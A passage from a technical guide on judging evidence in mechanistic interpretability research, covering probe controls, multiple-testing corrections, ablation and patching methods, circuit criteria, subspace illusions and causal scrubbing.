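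With this test, no layer of trained BERT clearly outperformed the randomised networks on sentiment, although every layer easily beat guessing. On parts of speech, only the middle layers clearly outperformed them. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The randomised networks in this experiment kept the trained token vectors, which already contained some geographic information, and the trained layers did clearly better only towards the end of the network.

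The sentiment probe's failure to beat a random network means that it gives no evidence of learned structure, but doesn't show that the model ignores sentiment. An average of token vectors preserves a good deal about which words a review contains, even if the vectors are random, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. A trained model has access to the same words and may well use them. Different controls test different explanations, so a researcher has to choose the one that fits the claim.

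| Control | What the researcher keeps | Likely explanation if the score stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, new probe | The model and its activations | Luck or a faulty evaluation |
| Control task | The model and the identity of each word | The probe memorises words |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | The information is already in the text |
| Random weights above trained token vectors | The architecture, the text and the token vectors | The token vectors already contain the information |

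A score that beats all four shows that the trained layers have added information that can be read from the activations. The model may still not use that information, and more correlational data won't show whether it does.

### Testing thousands of features at once

Suppose a researcher tests each of the 10,000 features in a dictionary for a correlation with refusal and accepts any result that would arise by chance no more than 1 per cent of the time. If none of the features is related to refusal, about 100 (10,000 × 0.01) will still pass. A paper that displays the best five, each with a fitting description, can look convincing even if all five correlations arose by chance.

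If 130 features pass, that is somewhat more than chance predicts. Perhaps 30 of the hits are real, but the total doesn't identify which 30.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here each feature would have to reach 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 1 per cent. This is strict, and it will miss weak but real associations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among the accepted ones. The researcher ranks all m results from the smallest p-value up, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k·q/m, and accepts everything up to that rank. With q at 10 per cent and 10,000 features, the fiftieth result would need a p-value of 0.0005 or less. If the procedure accepted 50 features, one would expect about five of them to be false. (The standard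 guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.)

Retesting on a fresh set of prompts can also filter out most chance correlations. Of 100 correlations that pass a test at the 1 per cent level by chance, only about one should pass again on the new data.

The correction also affects how many random networks a researcher needs. With 20, the smallest p-value the formula above can give is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below 0.05 and so low enough for one layer chosen in advance. Someone who tests all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/12, about 0.004, and so at least 239 random networks. With fewer, even a layer that beats every random network can't reach significance.

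Correcting for multiple tests does not rule out a common cause, such as the words about weapons in the refusal example, because a correlation produced by a common cause will recur in new samples.

### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

The researcher chose to have 10,000 features when training the autoencoder, but counting hits among them assumes that they are a fixed set of things inside the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same features. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones.

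"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports experiments on eight new autoencoders, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and on two existing ones for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder then reconstructs the activations better, the feature supplied missing information, but if the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the paper sorts features by the cosine similarity between each one's direction and its nearest neighbour in the smaller autoencoder. On GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

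The larger dictionaries contained features that the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller ones were incomplete. The larger dictionaries also used part of their capacity for finer versions of features that the smaller ones already had. Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, as if the autoencoder had merged them.

The sparsity penalty can explain the merging. If activations encode three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it can describe the blue square with a single feature, which lowers the penalty. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that they could interpret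 as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

A correlation between a feature and a behaviour depends partly on the dictionary. If a behaviour depends on blue, it correlates strongly with the blue feature in the small dictionary, but more weakly with the features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles in the large one. A researcher who finds only the blue-square feature may wrongly conclude that shape matters. Similarly, the Einstein feature might correlate with a behaviour only because the behaviour has to do with Germany.

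Leask and colleagues measured reconstruction, and their similarity threshold is a rule of thumb, so their experiments don't show which dictionary better accounts for what the model does. The researchers suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. A correlation that appears at several sizes deserves more credit than one that appears at a single size.

### What correlations can support

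Most of these controls matter less when a researcher only wants hypotheses to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements for this reason. In the refusal example, a list of 130 features is still useful even if 100 of them are there by chance, since ablating 130 features takes far less work than ablating 10,000. The list becomes misleading when a paper presents it as a finding and doesn't mention the other 9,870 tests.

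Correlations can also rule out some claims. If a direction carries the model's judgement that a request is harmful, activations along it should differ between harmful and harmless requests. If they don't, the claim is wrong, and no intervention is needed to show it. This test works best when the claim names a particular direction. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence that a whole layer lacks some information, because the layer may encode it nonlinearly. A missing correlation also doesn't refute every causal claim, because a model may fail without a component whose output hardly varies between prompts and therefore correlates with nothing.

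Correlational evidence is most valuable alongside an intervention. Removing or adding a direction puts the model in a state it might never reach by itself, so an effect on refusal leaves some doubt about whether the direction matters in ordinary use. A correlation in unaltered runs can reduce that doubt. For example, if v·h predicts which requests the model will refuse, including borderline ones, then it varies in ordinary use as we would expect if the direction causes refusal. The intervention in turn makes it less likely that the correlation is due only to a common cause.

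A correlation between a direction and a behaviour can count as evidence only on prompts that were not used to find the direction. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. The averages for those instructions must therefore differ along the direction, even if it has nothing to do with refusal.

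## Judging evidence from interventions

An intervention can show whether the rest of the model uses the information in an activation, but the result can be misleading in two ways. The output may stay the same even though the altered part matters, because another part performs the same function. The output may also change because the intervention affects it through a pathway that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

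### What to put in place of an activation

A researcher who ablates an attention head replaces the head's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over a dataset (mean ablation) or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation).

Zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a head adds nearly the same large vector on every prompt and later layers depend on it, setting the head to zero can wreck the output even though the head carries no information about the task. Using the mean activation instead avoids this problem, but the mean can be just as artificial. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the circle's centre, a state the neurons never enter. Mueller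 exempts features from sparse autoencoders from the objection to zeros because they are zero by default.

Resampling at least uses values that the component produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) attributes this argument to Chan and colleagues, who thought that replacing activations with zeros or means pushes a model too far from any state it could reach by itself. Resampling also lets the researcher choose what to change. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, while inserting them from an Italian version changes only the language.

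Resampling can't reveal components that respond the same way to both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a pair of prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led. Swapping activations between the prompts can locate components that distinguish the two politicians, but not one that represents that the answer should be a country. If resampling a head has no effect, the head may still matter for something the two prompts share.

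### Patching in both directions

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary for it.

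The usual score is a difference in logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one gives the log-odds between them. To compare results across prompts, researchers normalise the score. For denoising, the effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

With a clean score of 3, a corrupted score of −1 and a patched score of 2, the patch has closed (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75 of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A value of 0 means that it closed none of the gap, and 1 means that it closed all of it.

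Papers divide by different quantities, however, so their percentages may not be comparable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chat models' answers during training, divides by the original score. If noising a component lowers the score from 3 to 2, this gives an effect of 1/3, whereas dividing by a gap of 4 between the clean and corrupted runs gives 1/4.

Normalised effects need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as each component's share of the behaviour. If patching either of two attention heads alone fully restores the behaviour, each has an effect of 1 and the total is 2. If the behaviour needs both heads, each has an effect of 0 when patched alone.

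A high score can also reflect a component's position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses both words to produce the answer. Denoising that neuron fully restores the answer, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, since the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Looking only at denoising would therefore suggest that the neuron does the whole computation. Noising would identify the head, the neuron and both words.

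### Steering

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of a direction v to an activation h, while patching along v replaces the activation's value on that direction with its value from another run:

h → h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the activation from the other run. Here the two prompts determine the size of the change, whereas in steering the researcher picks α and often raises it until something happens.

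Suppose v·h lies between 0 and 10 on ordinary prompts and the model starts refusing harmless requests at a steering strength of α = 60. This shows that steering can make the model refuse, but it is weak evidence about what v does when v·h is in its ordinary range. An effect at α = 5 would be better evidence. Papers that report steering should therefore give the effect at several strengths, along with the ordinary range of v·h and a measure of whether the text is still coherent.

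### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Claims about circuits concern many components at once. Let M be the full set of components in the model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average score when only the components in S run normally and the researcher has replaced the activations of all the others. The three usual criteria are then:

| Criterion | Requirement | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
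| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small | Whether the circuit is sufficient |
| Completeness | \|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)\| is small for every K ⊆ C | Whether the circuit as a whole is necessary, or something outside it can take over |
| Minimality | For every component c in C, there is some K ⊆ C∖{c} for which \|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {c}))\| is large | Whether each member of the circuit is necessary once some others are gone |

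The sets K deal with redundancy. Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the right answer, so the score is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, because A alone scores 1. It is not complete, because removing K = {A} leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the full model still has B and scores 1. The circuit {A, B} is both faithful and complete. It is also minimal, because removing A changes the score once K = {B} has been removed, even though removing A alone does not.

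A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody tests them all. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) follow several earlier papers in using a simpler test of completeness. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that performance collapses. An incomplete circuit can easily pass this test. If a behaviour needs ten heads working together, a circuit with only one of them passes, because removing that head stops the behaviour. That circuit would fail the test of faithfulness, so a paper needs to report both tests.

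Heimersheim and Nanda say that most work on circuits shows only that a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

### Causes that an ablation misses

Philosophers discussed redundant causes long before anyone ablated a neural network. In a standard example, which Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. This is a case of overdetermination, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

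Difference-making has the same problem, because whether a component makes a difference depends on the state in which the other causes are held. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, the first makes a difference only when the second is disabled, and ablating only the first in an otherwise intact model doesn't test that case.

Redundancy in a network need not be exact. Mueller describes two neurons that both push a third towards the flat top of its response curve. Suppose the third neuron's activation is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is −4 when both inputs are off and each input adds 8. With both on, the activation is almost exactly 1. Ablating one input lowers it to 0.98, and ablating both lowers it to 0.02. A researcher who tests the inputs one at a time would probably discard both.

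Denoising does better here. The table shows the effect of patching one of two components, for three ways the components might combine.

| How A and B combine | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | The behaviour breaks | Nothing returns |
| Either is enough | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |
| Their contributions add up | Part of the behaviour is lost | Part of the behaviour returns |

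Chen and colleagues use this pattern in a method that searches for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising, then compares the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to groups in which every member is needed, while those that only denoising finds belong to redundant groups, in which one member is enough. Connections that both searches find have additive effects. The two searches must be about equally strict, or the method misclassifies some additive connections. Most circuit-discovery methods use only noising, so by this analysis they can't recover redundant groups completely, and methods that estimate effects from gradients miss these groups altogether. The derivation simplifies considerably by treating components as logic gates connected directly to the output.

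In the best-attested form of redundancy in language models, a backup component does little until another component fails, then takes over. Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 in the circuit for indirect object identification, where ablating a name mover head caused backup heads to take over. McGrath and colleagues described a similar response in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Interpretability researchers generally call this self-repair. Philosophers call the underlying pattern preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later.

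Self-repair can make a component look less important than it is. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the Hydra paper found that the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. Ablating a head that adds 1 and has no backup would lower it by the full 1. Ablation would therefore detect both heads but wrongly rank the second as more important.

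Path patching can help separate a head's own contribution from the model's response to losing it. The change reaches only one chosen later component, so a researcher can alter what the head sends directly to the output while the backup heads still receive their usual input. Comparing the direct effect of this change with the effect of an ordinary ablation shows roughly how much the backup heads compensate.

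Backups are also easier to find than simultaneous causes. After ablating the first head, a researcher can search again to see which components have become important. With simultaneous causes, no single ablation has an effect, so the researcher has to test combinations without a first result to guide the search. The 144 heads in GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples. Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. A component belongs in the causal graph if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting high activations into it produces the behaviour.

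Mueller concedes that in 2024 nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. But most papers drop effects below a threshold, so a published circuit can omit causes with small measured effects as well as those with none. If models store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, ablation studies will systematically under-report the mechanisms behind the more redundant kinds.

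Researchers miss another kind of cause when they keep only the components that affect the final output. Mueller uses the example of a hiker to show that dependence doesn't always carry along a causal chain. The hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have lived if there had been no boulder. In a small Pythia model, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing to explain what activates it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target, instead of the model's answer. The new circuit progressed from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences. These features are part of the mechanism even if removing any one of them hardly changes the answer.

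If ablating one component doesn't change the behaviour, that is weak evidence that the component plays no part in it. The evidence is stronger if denoising the component doesn't restore the behaviour either, and if ablating it still has no effect after the researcher disables the likely backups.

### Causes that an intervention invents

The opposite error can arise when a researcher changes an activation along only one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this error an interpretability illusion. A two-dimensional example is enough to demonstrate it.

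Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The first represents the concept and is +1 or −1 depending on the prompt. The second is 0 on every prompt. The rest of the model uses only b, so the output is always 0 and the concept has no effect on it.

Now a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1). Scaled to length one, this is v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The run to be changed has a = +1, so its activation is (1, 0) and its value along v is 1/√2. The other run has a = −1 and a value of −1/√2. The patch adds the difference, −√2, times v:

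(1, 0) − √2 · (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

The output moves from 0 to −1. Patching in the other direction moves it to +1, so the output follows the concept as if v represented it. Patching a alone gives (−1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Patching b alone changes nothing, because b is 0 in both runs.

The values of a differ between the prompts but don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The output does depend on b, but b is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary. Because v combines the two, patching along v uses the variation in a to push b to values it never has in ordinary runs.

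Removing the direction has a similar effect. Subtracting (v·h)v from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and subtracting it from (−1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The output again depends on the concept, but only because of the ablation. Experiments that remove a direction, as in the work on refusal, can therefore have the same problem.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, again using indirect object identification. They looked for a direction that the model uses to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the eighth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream after that layer.

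The shift in the table below is how much the patch reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the right name, as a percentage of their original value. A shift above 100 per cent means that the patched model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| Patched quantity | Shift in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
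| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name mover heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP seemed to account for nearly half of the model's preference. But replacing the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that no later computation uses also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both comparisons.

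Each of these MLPs has 3,072 internal activations but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space, three quarters of the total, are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that any MLP located between two components that communicate through the residual stream probably contains an illusory direction. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned information about names.

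They recommend searching in the residual stream instead. Every update at a given token position passes through it, so no earlier component can supply the missing signal by another route. This is somewhat reassuring about the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues removed from the residual stream, but removing or adding the direction may still have put the model in an unnatural state.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

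Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as facts about the geometry of activations, because activations from real inputs usually vary along some directions that later weights ignore. A good direction may therefore have a large disconnected part.

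Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third activation carries the signal. But part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is disconnected, because changes in which the two terms cancel don't affect the output. The part that does affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along only the part that affects the output raises it to just 1.8, 20 per cent of the full increase, so the test would reject the correct direction.

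This counterexample depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length one before patching. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that this part spans, which means rescaling it first. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this, and say in a footnote that it would make the apparent illusion worse. In this example, rescaling has the opposite effect. The remaining part (0, 0.4, 0.2) becomes about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect, so the correct direction passes.

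The test still doesn't work well, because the illusory direction passes too. In this network, (1, 1, 0) has the same readable part after rescaling, and so the same full effect. The output depends on only one direction, so any patch along it replaces everything that affects the output. The toy network therefore supports a weaker version of the objection, that removing the disconnected part doesn't always separate good directions from bad ones. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP can write to hundreds of dimensions, and the two learned directions gave very different results there.

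Wu and colleagues also criticise the measurements. Patching the direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they read as a failure to find anything, since they had seen rates of around 85 per cent in their own work. They point out that a large shift in log-odds can mean very little. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers this to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half but the answer stays the same. This is a fair warning about the metric, but GPT-2 Small's average log-odds on this task were about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so losing nearly half of that is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would flip the answer.

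A second experiment in the original paper, on factual recall, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may fit only that pair, and that its success shows little more than that the model can return the other answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, because that experiment used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

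The two groups largely agree on the facts about GPT-2 Small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70 per cent of the answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4 per cent by intervening on the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that has an effect in such a layer. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation to compare it with. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, which patching one direction would separate. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, partly because such directions also appear when the weights are random. Their view seems the better one for this MLP, but it rests on plausibility, and no experiment has settled the question.

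The two groups seem to have moved closer together. Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, is also an author of the peer-reviewed version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), who blame "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions in their abstract. Both groups' results agree on a comparison that matters more than the label when judging a paper. If patching a direction changes the behaviour but patching the whole component doesn't, the paper hasn't shown that the component carries the concept in ordinary runs.

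### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often try to confirm that part of a model stores a fact by editing that part. For example, if an edit to layer 6 makes a model say that the Louvre is in Rome, they may conclude that layer 6 stored the location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

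To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the token vectors of the subject, so that the model lost the answer, then restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. To edit the fact, they mainly used ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP's output weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored an edit by the share of the possible increase in that answer's probability:

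(after − before) / (1 − before).

Hase and colleagues found little relation between the strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits to the fact at that layer. If edits work best where a fact is stored, the two should be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

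ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the largest gains came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject.

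Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override that information. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Layers add to the residual stream one after another, so a strong enough edit at one layer may override what several others added.

The subspace illusion is one possible reason an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing did not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the success scores all fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route in a layer that never stored the fact. Mueller suggests that tracing may also miss some of the causes.

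These results come from short factual prompts and models that are small by current standards, and localisation may be a better guide to editing for other behaviours. They still weaken the common argument that an answer normally comes from a particular layer because editing that layer changes the answer. A successful edit adds little support for that claim, though it does show that the layer can control the answer, which is useful to someone who wants to change the model.

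### Controls to ask for

A reader can't rerun every experiment but can check whether a paper compared its result with suitable controls.

A circuit should be compared with random sets of components of the same number and kind. If someone ablates 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and accuracy falls by 60 points, the fall may simply reflect the loss of nearly a fifth of the model's heads. Ablating random sets of 26, with the same number from each layer as the circuit, shows how much damage to expect. If accuracy typically falls by 55 points with the random sets, there is little evidence that the circuit's heads matter more than others, whereas a typical fall of 5 points would be strong evidence that they do. A direction found by training needs a stricter control, because the search itself can produce an effect. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random MLP weights is a good example of such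 a control, since it repeats the whole search where there is nothing to find and measures how large an effect the search still produces.

The effect should also appear under several ablation methods, though disagreement between them can be informative. Suppose zeroing a head stops refusals, but resampling its output from harmless prompts changes nothing. The head probably supplies something the model needs on all prompts, and doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It may still matter for refusal, but there is less reason to think it detects harm. If only zero ablation has an effect, another likely explanation is that the unnatural activation disrupted the model's computation.

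Researchers can test whether an intervention is specific by measuring its effect on unrelated tasks. Hase and colleagues include such a measure for edits. After an edit that moves Paris to another country, the model should still place Marseille in France. After an intervention on refusal, the model should still be able to do arithmetic and write coherent text. Closely related tasks provide a stricter test. An intervention meant to act on refusals of harmful requests should have little effect on whether the model declines requests it is unable to fulfil.

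Finally, the real intervention and the control should change the activations by the same amount. This is easy to get wrong when the intervention removes a direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation of length 100 extends only about 1.6 (100/√4096) along a random direction. If it extends 20 along the refusal direction, removing that direction moves the activation by 20, while removing a random one moves it by 1.6. The random ablation would leave refusal intact even if any change of length 20 could break it. A fair control moves the activation by 20 in the random direction. Even this control may be too weak, since a model may hardly react to changes in directions along which its activations vary little. A stricter control uses the difference between the average activations on two unrelated kinds of prompt, such as recipes and weather reports, scaled to the same length.

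## Judging the proposed mechanism against its rivals

An ablation with good controls can show that a head or a direction matters for a behaviour, but not what that part computes. To defend an account of the computation, a researcher has to write it down as an algorithm, predict how altering its intermediate steps would change the output, and check that the corresponding changes to the model have the same effects. Even a perfect match is little evidence for that algorithm if a different one would have matched too.

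### Swapping the steps of an algorithm

The usual framework for such tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing that part affects the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z.

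The researcher first writes down an algorithm, for instance one that adds x and y to get a subtotal and then adds z, and guesses where the network holds the subtotal, say at a location L. To test the guess, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activation at L, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Researchers call this kind of activation patching, where the algorithm gives a definite prediction, an interchange intervention. The researcher repeats it for many pairs of inputs. The proportion of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

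This tests more than a probe can. A probe might decode z from L easily, but if the output follows the algorithm on every swap, later layers are not taking z from L.

The choice of inputs affects whether the test can distinguish the rival accounts. Each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding digit of (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two digits gives 12. That result fits equally well with the rival account that L holds y + z. Taking the activation from (4, 9, 5) instead distinguishes the accounts, because they predict different totals.

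| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 16 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested rivals like these on GPT-2 Small, using sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. The algorithm that adds all three at once scored perfectly at every layer, but that score doesn't show the order in which the network adds them. The three algorithms that compute a subtotal first had intermediate scores from layer 5 to layer 11. The paper takes this to suggest that the network doesn't move between stages of the sum in discrete steps. If so, none of the three describes it exactly.

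### Reading the score

A network can answer every input correctly and still fail the test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that correctly identifies whether both its inputs are true in all four possible cases. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. Each allows 16 swaps, one for every ordered pair of inputs, which makes 32 in total. The network disagreed with the algorithm on six of them, for an IIA of 81.25 per cent. Further training on the swaps raised this to 100 per cent without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

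A score of 81 per cent needs to be compared with a null control, which is the score from swapping activations at a location that has no effect on the output. Suppose each variable in the algorithm copies one of the inputs. Swaps at such a location leave the output unchanged, as the algorithm predicts for 12 of the 16 swaps. The location would therefore score 75 per cent, only six points lower. Papers should report this baseline or count only the swaps for which the algorithm predicts a change.

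For small tasks, researchers can check every swap. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) did this with a network whose weights they had set by hand to implement an algorithm. The task has two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Replacing both intermediate variables, each from its own source input, gives 81³ or 531,441 combinations of an original input and two source inputs. The network agreed with the algorithm every time. In a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the swaps, and they usually have to search for the variables first.

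The method does give negative results. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues compared two networks on difficult logical inference problems. A BERT model solved 88 per cent of them, and its internal states partly matched the logical algorithm behind the problems. A weaker type of network solved 46 per cent and showed no such match.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced a stricter test of the same kind. A hypothesis about a model specifies which activations matter and which of their properties matter, so changing anything else should not affect the model's performance. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number of the input exceeds 3. Then A's activation on an input that begins with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on one that begins with 8. A component that the hypothesis treats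 as irrelevant can take its activation from any input. Causal scrubbing works back from the output through several layers, making all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. A score of 100 per cent means that the model does as well as before, and 0 per cent means that it does no better than if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

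The textbook account of how a two-layer model completes repeated sequences is that one head copies and a second matches. On this test, the account recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance on web text chosen so that repetition would often help. Redwood Research then allowed the second-layer head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some pathways that the simple account had left out, which raised the figure to 86 per cent. Ablating the two heads would hardly have distinguished the two versions, because the heads are essential in both.

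A higher score does not always mean a better explanation. Redwood Research also studied a small model that judges whether the parentheses in a sequence balance. A hypothesis about which three heads pass the important information to the output scored 93 per cent. A version that also specified where those heads got their information scored 72 per cent. The first hypothesis allows fewer replacements, so the test has fewer ways to show that it is wrong.

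### When errors cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post, tested the method on artificial computations whose workings were known in advance. The method did well when the computation made no mistakes. For a program that added four digits in a certain order, hypotheses with the wrong order produced larger errors than the correct one, and the errors were larger for worse hypotheses.

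The false positives appeared when the computation itself was inaccurate. In one example, a program adds up a list of numbers and always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, causal scrubbing replaces it with a randomly chosen one.

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
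|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

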